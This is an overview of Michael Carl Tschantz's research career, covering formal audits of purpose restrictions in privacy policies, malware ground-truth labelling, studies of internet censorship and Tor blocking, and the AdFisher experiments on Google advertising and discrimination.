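# Michael Carl Tschantz: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to ICSI Berkeley

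## Who is Michael Carl Tschantz, and what did the doctorate at Carnegie Mellon establish?

Michael Carl Tschantz is a computer scientist who works on privacy, security and discrimination in automated systems. He completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2012, moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), an independent non-profit in Berkeley affiliated with the university. The CSAuthors bibliography *Michael Carl Tschantz* lists at least 48 papers from 2004 to 2023, on subjects including trading software, privacy policies, malware, internet censorship and the definition of discrimination. The best-known paper introduced AdFisher, a tool that runs randomised experiments on online advertising. Much of this work addresses the problem that an auditor usually sees only what a person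 or a system did, and has to work out from that how they used someone's data.

### Early papers and doctoral study

Tschantz's first papers, from 2004, describe Botticelli, a software agent for managing a supply chain under uncertainty. A 2005 paper covers verifying access-control policies, the rules for who may read or change which data, and "change-impact analysis", which identifies what revising those rules would change. He published further papers on access control and confidentiality in 2006 and 2008. His doctorate combines both interests, using a mathematical model of planning under uncertainty to check whether people followed a policy.

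Academic Tree, an online genealogy of researchers, lists Tschantz among Wing's graduate students at Carnegie Mellon on its page *Jeannette M. Wing*. Wing had taught there since 1985 and twice headed the computer science department, according to Columbia University's *Jeannette M. Wing*. A project poster by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, lists Wing and Anupam Datta, also of Carnegie Mellon, as its principal investigators. The bibliography gives the title and year of Tschantz's thesis, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions* (2012), but doesn't list his thesis committee or any earlier degrees.

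*Formal Methods for Privacy*, a survey article Tschantz published with Wing in August 2009, shows the programme behind the thesis. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system should do and proving that it does so. Tschantz and Wing argued that privacy needs such techniques but does not fit the existing ones neatly. Following the legal scholar Daniel Solove, they treated privacy as a bundle of related rights. Solove's list of violations includes "secondary use", which means using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. They also distinguished privacy from security. The owner of a secure system wants it to be secure, but privacy benefits the people whose data a system holds rather than the organisation that controls it, so those people have reason to want proof.

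### What makes an action "for" a purpose

Tschantz wrote his thesis on secondary use. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use a patient's record only with the patient's authorisation or for a fixed list of purposes, such as treatment and billing. Yahoo promised in its privacy policy not to use the content of stored emails for marketing. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing call an "only for" rule like HIPAA's an exclusivity rule and a "not for" rule like Yahoo's a prohibitive rule. Both are purpose restrictions, and checking either requires first deciding what an action was for.

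Earlier tools skipped that step and relied on people to label which purpose each role, workflow or request served. One group of researchers attached purposes to job roles, so anyone whose role matched a record's purpose could open it, and the system did not control what they did with it afterwards. Others approved whole sequences of steps, called workflows, but left the auditor to judge by intuition which workflows belonged to which purpose. A third proposal, "Hippocratic databases", flagged requests that looked unlike earlier requests with the same stated purpose. That may work in practice, but it doesn't explain what a purpose is.

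Tschantz and colleagues proposed defining an action as for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The action does not have to further the purpose, because a physician who orders a test that finds nothing still ordered it for diagnosis. It does not have to be necessary either. If a physician can reach a diagnosis by either consulting a specialist or taking an MRI scan, neither is necessary, but whichever the physician picks is for diagnosis.

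They settled on a condition weaker than necessity, borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causation. An action is redundant, and therefore not for a purpose, if the purpose would be satisfied just as well with that action removed from the sequence and the others unchanged.

To turn this into something a computer can check, they modelled planning as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has five parts:

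- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is clear";
- a set of actions;
- a transition function t, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function r, which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

The reward function stands for the purpose: the higher the number, the better the action serves it. This suits purposes like marketing, which nobody ever finishes. A strategy picks one action for each state. If V(s) is the most that any strategy can expect to earn from state s onwards, then the value of taking action a in that state and planning perfectly afterwards is

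Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ t(s, a)(s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A strategy is optimal if its action in every state has a Q equal to V.

Discounting already rules out some padding, because a needless step before a reward delays the reward. But a needless step after the last reward doesn't reduce the total reward, so an ordinary MDP permits it. A physician who had reached a diagnosis could keep mailing the record to other clinics and still count as planning optimally for treatment. The thesis work therefore adds an action called Stop, which earns zero and after which nothing more happens. It then excludes any optimal strategy if another optimal strategy follows the same path but stops sooner in at least one case. Tschantz and colleagues proved that at least one optimal strategy always remains. They also proved that the condition can be checked locally, by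 testing whether every action the strategy chooses other than Stop has a Q above zero.

### The audit, and a physician under suspicion

Their algorithm, AUDIT, takes a model of the workplace and a log of states and actions. In its basic form it assumes that the log is complete. It runs as follows:

1. Check that the log is possible at all: every state and action exists in the model, each state can follow from the one before, and the person took the same action whenever the same state came up. If not, return "true".
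2. Solve the MDP to find V for every state.
3. For each logged action, compute Q. If Q is below V, the action was a worse choice than another one open to the person. Return "true".
4. If Q is zero or less and the action was not Stop, the action was redundant. Return "true".
5. If every action passes, return "false".

"True" means that nobody planning for this purpose alone would have produced this log. Under an exclusivity rule, that is a violation.

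In the worked example, a physician takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends the record for analysis to a private practice that the physician owns. The hospital allows such referrals only for treatment, and the auditor suspects that this one was made for profit. In the model, the X-ray allows an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is unclear, and a diagnosis requires the practice's own test, which succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 and everything else is worth nothing. The example doesn't specify a discount factor, so this report uses γ = 0.9.

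If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the record out first and diagnosing afterwards is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending the record out after a clear X-ray is therefore an inferior choice, and AUDIT reports a violation if the log contains it. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record out is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and giving up is worth zero, so a physician planning for treatment would send it.

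Any discount factor below 1 would give the same first verdict as 0.9, because a delayed 12 would still be worth less than an immediate 12. But the assumption that a second opinion adds nothing matters a great deal. If the practice's analysis raised the quality of the diagnosis from 12 to 14, the referral would be worth 12.6 and there would be no violation. A dispute about motive therefore becomes a dispute about the numbers in the model, which is probably easier to settle.

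Suppose the physician with the unclear X-ray cares only about money, and the practice earns 9 for each record it receives. Sending the record is again the best move, but now because it earns money. An auditor who finds an X-ray and then a referral in the log cannot tell which plan the physician was following. This gives the physician what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability", and they conclude that proving compliance with an exclusivity rule is practically impossible. They do not think this matters much, because such a person is at worst "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons".

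Both the conference paper and the longer technical report, Tschantz, Datta and Wing's *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (2012), go further and state that the same strategy is optimal for treatment and for profit. This contradicts their own numbers. Under the profit rewards, sending the record after a clear X-ray earns 9 and diagnosing earns nothing, so a physician seeking profit would act differently from one seeking to treat the patient in nine cases out of ten. Even the log with the unclear X-ray fits profit only up to the referral, because the diagnosis that follows earns nothing and AUDIT would class it as redundant. Any small fee for the diagnosis would fix that part of the example. It is still true that the same action can be optimal for two purposes in the same situation, and then no log of actions can distinguish them.

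A prohibitive rule, such as "not for profit", reverses the logic. If AUDIT shows that nobody planning for profit would have produced the log, the physician complied. If the log does fit profit, the result is inconclusive, and Tschantz and colleagues advise investigating only where no permitted purpose also explains the log. The proof of compliance also depends on the reward function being accurate. Under the profit rewards above, the worthless final diagnosis would clear even the physician who made the needless referral. The method tests for someone who pursues only one purpose, so it works poorly for people with mixed motives.

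### Cost and the burden of modelling

Tschantz and colleagues wrote a working version of AUDIT that solves the MDP approximately. It may miss a violation but will not report a false one. They tested it on a question a compliance officer might face: whether a physician may read the record of someone who might become a patient, when a regional organisation stores medical records for a whole area. Reading the record helps the physician treat that one person, while spending an hour on the medical literature helps with every patient.

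Across 33 versions of the model, reading the record was usually unacceptable unless its benefit exceeded that of studying by a large factor. That factor is roughly the chance that any patient comes next divided by the chance that this one does. At a large hospital, where a given person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next patient, it is about 9,700. A hospital could turn this into a rule against opening a record without some reason to expect the patient.

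The audit was slow even on these tiny models. With a physician who remembers two past actions, the model has 64 states and 1,088 possible transitions, and one run took between 1.3 and 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three remembered actions, a run took between about 4 and 70 minutes. Tschantz and colleagues had not optimised the code, but the number of states grows so fast with memory that faster code would only delay the problem.

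They acknowledged two further problems. To use AUDIT, an auditor needs a log of what the employee did and a model of everything the employee could have done, and such a model is hard to build for a real hospital. The second problem is that an MDP describes a perfect planner, whereas real physicians do not optimise expected discounted rewards, so the test holds them to what the conference paper calls "unrealistically high standards". Years later at ICSI, Tschantz and Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech tried to represent the social context of an information flow in a form similar to an MDP. They found it too rigid to accommodate disagreement about what state a system is in, according to CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019).

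### Do people read "purpose" this way?

A formal definition of a word is of little use for enforcing a policy if the people bound by the policy mean something else by it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants read a hospital policy that allowed staff to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treating that patient. They then read four short stories about a case worker who shares a record. The stories differed in whether the case worker's plan aimed to treat the patient or cut the hospital's costs, and whether the specialist succeeded in treating the patient.

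The survey drew 207 responses. Tschantz and colleagues dropped 20 people who got more than one factual check question wrong, which left 187. The table gives their answers on whether the case worker obeyed the policy. Respondents not shown in it answered "I don't know".

| Plan aimed at | Treatment succeeded? | Obeyed | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treatment | No | 95% | 4% |
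| Cutting costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cutting costs | No | 17% | 79% |

The rival definitions give different answers in the two middle rows. When the case worker planned for treatment and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When treatment succeeded but the case worker had not planned for it, 71% said the case worker had broken the policy. Changing the plan changed the share answering "obeyed" by more than 70 percentage points, while changing the outcome changed it by at most seven.

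The 17% in the last row are harder to explain, since neither definition predicts them. One clue comes from a pilot study with ten participants, one of whom reasoned that the case worker had obeyed the policy because the specialist, at least, would try to treat the patient. Some people seem to judge the purpose by what the recipient will do with the record rather than by what the sender was thinking.

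Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge the survey's main weakness. Every story mentioned a plan and its goal, which may have primed participants to think about plans, and people without that prompt might have judged by results. The survey also used a single policy in a single setting. It is good evidence against the "furthering" definition, which had to hold in every case and plainly failed in this one, but weaker evidence for the planning definition across privacy policies in general.

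### From actions to information

The 2012 work covers actions that an auditor can see, such as sending a record. Many policies instead restrict how someone uses information they already have, which an auditor cannot see. For example, an advertising network may promise not to use gender for marketing and still fetch database records that contain it. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013), presented at a European security conference in Egham, England, extended the theory to such policies. Tschantz was at Berkeley by then, but he and Wing had done most of their work on it at Carnegie Mellon.

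The new model is a partially observable MDP, in which the planner cannot see the true state and has to form beliefs about it from observations. Using information here means acting on a distinction between observations. Tschantz and colleagues therefore simulate ignorance of the forbidden information by treating observations that differ only in that information as identical, and then ask what the best plan would be.

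In their example, a network picks one of three advertisements. The first is worth 9 if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man, the third is worth the reverse, and the second is worth 7 for everyone. A network free to use gender looks it up, then shows the first to women and the third to men. If the network does not know the visitor's gender, and men and women visit in equal numbers, the first and third are each worth 6 on average, so the second is the best choice. An auditor who sees the network start with the first or the third has grounds for suspicion, but can conclude only that the network did not plan well for marketing without knowing gender. It may have used gender, pursued some other aim, held different beliefs about its visitors or planned badly.

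The stricter of two definitions of obedience, which Tschantz and colleagues call cognitive, requires the network to actually choose its strategy by planning in simulated ignorance. They proved that any system that follows such a strategy has noninterference, an established property in computer security which means that changing the protected input does not change what an observer sees. Earlier methods of testing for noninterference generally needed access to the program, which an auditor of an outside company does not have. If the system under audit is a person, there is no program to inspect.

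Under the looser definition, called behaviourist, the network's actions need only match some plan that ignores gender. This is the definition that an auditor can check, but it misses some uses of gender. If the second advertisement came in two equally good versions, the network could show one to women and the other to men. Each visitor's log would match a permitted plan, even though the network was using gender. Tschantz and colleagues reply that this use cannot be for marketing, because it brings no marketing benefit, so the network must have some other purpose. An auditor can still detect it by comparing how the network treats a woman with how it treats a man, which requires no model of anyone's plans. AdFisher later automated such comparisons on live advertising.

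## How did Tschantz come to ICSI, and what did the work there on security and censorship find?

### The move to Berkeley

The earliest sign of the move to California is the 2013 paper on information use, which lists Tschantz's affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, with no job title. Tschantz also had new co-authors that year. The bibliography *Michael Carl Tschantz* lists Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar, both computer scientists at the university, among the co-authors of a paper on "adversarial drift", the way attackers change to escape detection. By 2015, when the AdFisher paper came out, Tschantz's affiliation was ICSI. The papers don't show exactly when the move happened or what post Tschantz held at the university.

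Some researchers hold posts at both ICSI and the university, which makes affiliations hard to determine. In its programme for a privacy conference in January 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission (2016) listed Tschantz under the university in the agenda but under ICSI in the biography. Serge Egelman, a later co-author who studies how people make decisions about privacy, spoke at the same conference. He was a senior researcher at ICSI and had a research faculty appointment at the university. By August 2017 Tschantz was a senior researcher at ICSI too, according to the research grant announcement *Decision systems that respect privacy, fairness* (2017).

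The latest entry in the bibliography, last updated in November 2025, is an October 2023 preprint. No paper, talk or affiliation from 2024 to 2026 has turned up elsewhere, so Tschantz's current position is unclear.

### Malware labels that change over time

The conference biography lists "securing machine learning" among Tschantz's subjects at the time. Much of that work concerned malware. To train a program to recognise malware, researchers need a large set of files already labelled malicious or harmless, and experts are too slow to label hundreds of thousands of new files a day. Many researchers therefore get their labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through dozens of anti-virus products and reports every verdict. The products often disagree and change their verdicts.

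In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured how much antivirus vendors' verdicts change over time. Their data covered 1.1 million program files that people submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% had gained at least five detections by the last scan, while only 0.25% had lost five or more. So vendors rarely flag a harmless program, but they miss a lot of new malware and detect it later, which makes a "harmless" verdict on the day a file appears weak evidence.

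The usual way to combine the verdicts is to call a file malicious if at least *k* of *n* products flag it. This gives a careful vendor's verdict the same weight as an erratic one's. In *Better Malware Ground Truth*, Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015) instead assumed that each file has a hidden true label, which each vendor reports with some rate of error. Their method needs no expert labels. It starts by guessing the true labels, estimates each vendor's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats. *Maat* (2020), a later malware paper, explains that this method gives more weight to vendors whose verdicts are consistent.

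On 279,327 files, the model in *Better Malware Ground Truth* predicted the labels that vendors eventually settled on more accurately than any vote-counting rule. But better labels are only useful if they produce better detectors, and *Maat* points out that Kantchelian and colleagues left it to future work to test whether they do.

Better labels can also mislead if researchers use them too early. Suppose no vendor recognises a new piece of malware in its first week. A detector in use that week has no correct label to train on. A researcher who runs the test two years later can train on the final verdict, which removes the hardest part of the task. Miller and colleagues measured the effect by testing the same detector under three sets of rules, allowing it to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. For final labels, they used vendors' verdicts from at least eight months after data collection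 ended and called a file malicious if four or more of 32 vendors flagged it.

| Files used for training | Labels used for training | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of older and newer files | Final | 92% |
| Only files older than the test files | Final | 91% |
| Only files older than the test files | Those available at the time | 72% |

Some earlier researchers had already insisted on training only on older files. In this test, that precaution changed the result by one percentage point, while using the labels available at the time changed it by another 19. The detector missed 28% of malware, but a conventional test would have shown 9%.

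Part of the difference could come from VirusTotal, which doesn't update a file's label until somebody submits the file again. To check, Miller and colleagues repeated the test and revealed each file's final label a fixed time after the file first appeared. At a more lenient false positive rate of 1%, detection rose from 76% to 80% with a four-week delay and to 84% with a one-week delay, still below the 92% in the conventional tests. Both delays are generous assumptions, since real malware can escape every vendor for much longer than a month.

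They also studied how best to use a few human experts. Their system sent reviewers files that no vendor had flagged and that the detector scored as suspicious, but not highly enough to label as malware automatically. Unreviewed files in this group were treated as harmless, so a review changed a label only if the reviewer found malware. It therefore made sense to send the files most likely to be malware. Detection rose from 72% to 77% with ten reviews a day, and to 89% with 80 a day. The standard method, which selects the files whose classification is least certain, did 17 points worse.

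The expert reviewer was simulated, however, and revealed the final label, which came from the vendors' later verdicts. When Miller and colleagues had the reviewer catch only 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, detection fell to 82%. That figure is probably a better guide to what a security company could expect, although they did not compare the simulated errors with those of real analysts.

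### What censors do and what researchers prepare for

A government that censors the internet has a similar detection problem. It must identify forbidden traffic quickly, and every false positive blocks traffic it wants to allow. In this work, Tschantz sided with the people trying to evade detection. His main collaborators were Sadia Afroz of ICSI and Vern Paxson, who listed both ICSI and the university as affiliations. The three had already written *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship* (2014) with Tygar.

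Two years later, *SoK* (2016), by Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, compared the attacks that researchers try to withstand with those that censors had carried out. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organises existing research. One of the paper's four authors remained anonymous in protest because the conference had accepted support from the US National Security Agency.

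Most of the evidence concerns Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a series of computers called relays. China blocked Tor's website in 2008. In 2009 it downloaded Tor's public list of relays and blocked their addresses. Tor's developers had prepared relays that were not on the public list, called "bridges", and gave out their addresses through a web page and by email. Chinese censors requested bridge addresses the same way and blocked them too.

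In 2011 the censors began to recognise Tor by the distinctive list of encryption methods its software offers when opening a connection. They then connected to the suspected server, posing as a user, and blocked it if it replied as a Tor server would. Tor's developers responded with add-ons that disguise the traffic, and later with ones that do not reply to unknown clients.

Tschantz and colleagues examined 31 studies of censorship to see how typical this was, but only four dealt with the blocking of circumvention tools. They therefore collected 747 posts from Tor's blog and 13,337 reports from its bug tracker, dating from December 2007 to March 2015. They trained a classifier on 20 items already known to describe censorship, and it found 16 more. Their list of incidents affecting Tor has 34 entries from 11 countries, 22 of them from China or Iran.

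For the research side, Tschantz and his colleagues read 55 documents, including 33 academic papers, and recorded every criterion that developers had used to evaluate their tools. They found 23 goals and 74 ways of measuring them, and developers agreed little on which to use. Developers seldom mentioned a measure that their own tool failed, and Tschantz and his colleagues suspect that many discussed only the criteria they expected their tools to meet.

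Censors and researchers differed most in the stage they focused on. Censors attacked the opening of a connection, or the earlier stage when users look for the software or a server's address. In 2012, for example, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates detected Tor by the same encryption setting in the server's first reply. Researchers paid more attention to what happens once the connection is running, such as whether packet sizes and timing look like a Skype call. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that censors prefer the opening because it looks nearly the same for every user and takes little time to inspect.

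Censors also kept to less demanding methods, either watching traffic pass or sending their own probes to suspicious servers. In the incidents, they never altered a user's traffic in transit to see how the other end would react, which would require equipment that can manipulate packets as fast as they arrive. Five of the 37 attacks in the research papers relied on altering traffic this way.

The last difference is what happens when a monitor misses a packet, as every monitor sometimes does. If a censor looks for a packet that only Tor sends, a missed packet lets one Tor user through. If the censor looks for the absence of a packet that every real Skype call contains, a missed packet can cut off a real call. Real censors mostly used attacks that let too much through when they failed, while many attacks in the papers would have blocked legitimate traffic.

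Tschantz and colleagues advised developers to protect the opening of a connection first and to worry more about simple observation and probing than about elaborate manipulation. They asked researchers who find a weakness in someone else's tool to describe a specific attack, so that others can judge what it would cost a censor. They also wanted evaluations to start from users' needs rather than the tool's strengths. Of the 33 academic papers, only six mentioned the cost of running the system. Nine mentioned usability, but none tested it with users.

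Tschantz and his colleagues proposed thinking of a tool for evading censorship as a way to turn money into useful uncensored traffic. By that standard, a tool with a known weakness may still be worth releasing if censors take long enough to exploit it. That time has varied widely. China blocked the website and server list of VPN Gate, a volunteer network, three days after its launch in 2013, by which time it had more than 5,000 Chinese users. Iran detected Tor in 2011 by the unusual lifetime of its security certificates. Tor's developers switched to a less odd but still fixed lifetime, and Iran took about a year and a half to notice. The researchers also suggested keeping some new tools in reserve for elections and other political events, when censors tend to tighten controls.

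The list of incidents is biased because it relies heavily on one project that documents its troubles unusually well and includes only attacks that somebody noticed. A crude blocking rule is probably easier to diagnose than a statistical one, and for several incidents the method is unknown. Censors also had no reason to use advanced attacks on advanced tools that nobody had deployed. The paper makes a good case for fixing simple weaknesses first and accepts that research on future censors has value too. It gives much less guidance on what censors would do once the simple attacks stopped working.

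Some researchers now study the kind of attack that the 2016 paper found in practice. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026), which cites the 2016 paper, is about attacks on Snowflake, a tool that sends Tor users' traffic through volunteers' web browsers. Enumeration means collecting the addresses of a tool's servers to block them, as China did with Tor's bridges. One paper isn't enough to tell whether the field's priorities have changed.

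### Websites that turn visitors away

A website may still block someone who gets past a censor. It sees a Tor user's traffic coming from the last relay in the chain, called the exit, which many users share. If the site blocks the exit's address because one person abused it, everyone else using it loses access too. The bibliography *Michael Carl Tschantz* lists a 2017 study of this problem, *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, by Rachee Singh, Rishab Nithyanand and five others, including Afroz, Tschantz and Paxson.

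Other websites block visitors from whole countries. Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions*, set out to show that this happens on a measurable scale. They looked for sites that were available in some regions but unavailable throughout others, and checked every suspected case by hand. They then used traceroute, a standard tool that shows how far a packet gets along its route, to confirm that the website's server was responsible. Earlier researchers could identify such blocking only when the website disclosed it. The method usually can't show why a site blocks a region, and Afroz and colleagues were confident of the reason only in some cases where the site gave one.

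A companion paper, *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2018), lists some of the many possible reasons. American websites have blocked Iran and Cuba because of economic sanctions. YouTube has blocked videos in Germany over copyright, and some sites shut out American visitors after a 2018 law against sex trafficking made their operators worry about liability for what users post. Sites may also block European visitors rather than comply with the European Union's data protection rules, or block countries they associate with attacks.

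Researchers who count every unreachable page as censored will blame governments for decisions made by companies. The paper also warns against assuming that a block by the website's own server is never censorship, since a government could pressure the site into blocking visitors. Visitors also have trouble telling who blocked them or why, because error pages often don't include that information.

### Google's guesses and browser fingerprints

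Two further papers deal with what companies can learn about people who are free to browse. Google's Ad Settings page showed users some of the demographic characteristics that Google had inferred about them. The AdFisher experiments had tested how those settings affected advertisements and how browsing affected the settings. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018), which Tschantz wrote with Egelman, Jaeyoung Choi, Nicholas Weaver and Gerald Friedland, examined whether the inferences were correct. The study needed real people because a simulated visitor has no true age or gender to compare with Google's inference. Until then, the popular press had checked the page's accuracy only with small-scale anecdotes. A first version of the paper appeared as an ICSI technical report in 2016.

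Companies can also recognise a returning visitor by browser fingerprinting, which combines details such as screen size, installed fonts and software version that together may be unique to one browser. Unlike a cookie, a fingerprint leaves nothing on the user's computer to delete. Some privacy tools try to prevent fingerprinting by giving every user the same values for these details, and others by changing the values over time.

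In *The Effectiveness of Privacy Enhancing Technologies against Fingerprinting* (2018), Amit Datta, Jianan Lu and Tschantz compared tools meant to protect users from browser fingerprinting. A new tool has few users, so there is little real-world data on how well it hides them. A laboratory test can show what the tool changes, but not how common the resulting fingerprint would be. The researchers combined the two approaches by running experiments to model how each tool alters a browser's details, then applying that model to data from browsers in ordinary use.

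Tor's browser gave the most protection of the tools they tested. Some others behaved inconsistently, and Datta and colleagues concluded that this can do more harm than good. For example, if a tool disguises the browser's name but leaves other details that contradict it, the combination may be rare enough to make the user easier to recognise. The three published a version of the study at a web research conference in 2019.

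## How did Tschantz and colleagues test Google's advertising for discrimination?

Outsiders cannot read the software that selects Google's advertisements, but they can pose as different users and compare the ads each one receives. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) explains what such a comparison can prove. Tschantz wrote the paper with Amit Datta and Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon and with Wing, who had moved to Microsoft Research.

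### Use of information as cause and effect

Other researchers had already made such comparisons, mostly by intuition. One group simulated three users, two of them identical, and concluded that Google used a piece of information if the third user's ads differed from the identical pair's much more than the pair's ads differed from each other. But with only three users, a result that extreme would occur by chance at least one time in six.

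Tschantz and colleagues started from noninterference, the security property in the 2013 paper on information use. A system that lacks this property for a given input uses that input in some way. In experimental science, a factor has an effect if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system uses an input, in the security sense, exactly when the input has a causal effect on the output. Researchers can therefore use randomised experiments, like those in drug trials, to investigate a website's use of data.

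Tschantz and colleagues also proved that no outside test can show with certainty that a system uses a piece of information, because a system that ignores its inputs could have produced any sequence of advertisements an auditor records. An experiment can only make that explanation very unlikely. It also cannot show that a company does not use the information, because another test might detect a use that this one missed.

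An outsider cannot hold advertisers' bids constant, so the experiments treat Google and its advertisers as a single system. A positive result means that the information made a difference somewhere in that system. Google might have used it directly or passed it to an advertiser who then changed a bid.

### Why ordinary tests fail

Many statistical tests assume that observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. To see whether this holds for advertisements, Tschantz and colleagues had two browsers reload a *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times, once a minute. Each browser received one kind of advertisement for a while before switching to another. In a second experiment, browsers running alone received 37 different advertisements, while browsers running alongside seven others received 25. Three repetitions showed a difference in the same direction. Browsers running at the same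 time evidently affect one another's advertisements, perhaps because they draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

The permutation test avoids both assumptions. Suppose an experimenter randomly picks four of eight browsers to visit car websites, then counts the car advertisements each of the eight receives. If the visits made no difference, each browser would have received the same advertisements in either group, so the labels "treated" and "untreated" would be arbitrary. There are 70 ways to choose four browsers out of eight. If the four treated browsers have the four highest counts, only one of those 70 choices gives so large a gap between the groups. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment had no effect, is then 1/70, or about 0.014. The calculation relies on the random assignment and doesn't require a model of how Google works.

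Tschantz and colleagues compared the permutation test with the chi-squared test, a standard method that here treated each advertisement as an independent observation. They ran a car experiment 20 times with ten browsers. The chi-squared test reported a significant difference every time, and a permutation test based on the number of car-related advertisements did so 18 times. But the chi-squared test also produced more false positives. When neither group visited any car websites, it reported 12 significant differences, while each version of the permutation test reported one.

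The results also depended on what they counted. When they recorded only whether each browser had received any car advertisement, rather than how many, the permutation test detected nothing in any of the 20 runs. An experimenter who doesn't know what to look for could easily choose a useless measure.

### How AdFisher works

AdFisher uses machine learning to choose the measure. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, describe the procedure:

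1. Start ten fresh Firefox browsers on one machine, with no history or cookies. These ten form a block.
2. Randomly assign five to each group and apply the treatments, such as visiting a list of websites or changing the gender on Google's Ad Settings page.
3. Once all ten have finished, have each collect text advertisements from a news site, usually by reloading a *Times of India* page ten times.
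4. Repeat with new blocks, typically 100 in all.
5. Use the first 90% of the data to train a classifier, a program that predicts a browser's group from the titles and web addresses of its advertisements.
6. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 10%. Then shuffle the group labels within each block, up to a million times, and count how often the shuffled labels give an accuracy at least as high.

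The blocks allow an experiment to run for days without comparing a browser from Monday with one from Wednesday. Keeping the last 10% of the data separate guards against patterns that fit the training data only by luck. A classifier searches thousands of possible patterns and will always find some like this, but they should fail on browsers it has never seen.

### What the experiments found

Datta and colleagues ran 21 experiments in May and July 2014, with 17,370 simulated users and more than 600,000 advertisements. The table shows the main ones. Guessing would be about 50% accurate. The p-values are not corrected for the number of experiments, but correcting them did not change which of these results were significant at the 5% level. The smallest p-value, 0.0000053, is what the method gives when none of a million shuffles does as well as the real labels.

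| Difference between the groups | Month and news site | Browsers | Advertisements | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited substance-abuse websites | May, *Times of India* | 1,000 | 42,624 | 81% | 0.0000053 |
| Visited substance-abuse websites | July, *Times of India* | 1,000 | 34,408 | 98% | 0.0000053 |
| Visited substance-abuse websites | July, *Guardian* | 1,000 | 19,848 | 62% | 0.0075 |
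| Removed an interest in dating | May, *Times of India* | 1,000 | 35,737 | 74% | 0.0000053 |
| Removed an interest in dating | July, *Times of India* | 900 | 22,913 | 59% | 0.070 |
| Gender setting, then job websites | May, *Times of India* | 1,000 | 43,393 | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| Gender setting, then job websites | July, *Times of India* | 1,000 | 35,032 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Gender setting, then job websites | July, *Guardian* | 1,000 | 22,596 | 57% | 0.12 |

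The substance-abuse experiments tested whether Ad Settings showed users what information about them Google's advertising system was using. In May, 500 browsers visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while a control group of another 500 waited. Afterwards, the first group received advertisements for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed about 3,400 times, and the control group never did. (The paper's text gives 3,309, but the rows in its table add up to 3,409.) Yet the Ad Settings page listed no interests for any browser in the first group.

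Watershed's site was among the 100, so Datta and colleagues suspected "remarketing", in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its website. Google's policy prohibited remarketing based on health information. The researchers considered the advertisements a breach of that policy, but did not accuse Google of breaking it, because the centre might have set up the campaign itself.

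The dating experiments tested whether changing the settings affected the advertisements users saw. All the browsers visited a dating website, and half then removed "Dating & Personals" from their listed interests. In May, browsers that kept the interest received an advertisement titled "Are You Single?" 2,433 times, compared with 78 times for those that had removed it. In a smaller test in July, with 100 browsers, the researchers counted advertisements containing "dating", "romance" or "relationship", and found that removing the interest cut the number from 109 to 34. The corrected p-value was 0.0456, just below the 5% threshold. Similar keyword tests for weight loss were inconclusive, so the evidence that users could avoid an unwanted subject comes mainly from the dating experiments.

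In the gender experiment, half the browsers had their gender set to male and half to female, and all then visited the same 100 employment websites. The two advertisements that best identified a male browser came from the same career coaching service and promoted jobs paying more than $200,000. Male browsers received them 1,852 times and female browsers 318 times. The advertisements that best identified a female browser were for a general job site and for car parts and servicing.

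This was the only one of five gender experiments with a significant result. Even after correction for five attempts, the p-value was 0.0000265, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the difference came almost entirely from one advertiser. In July the coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, always to male browsers, which was too few to establish significance. Browsers that set a gender but did not visit job websites also showed no detectable difference. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the gender setting changed who saw one campaign in May 2014, but very little evidence about job advertising in general.

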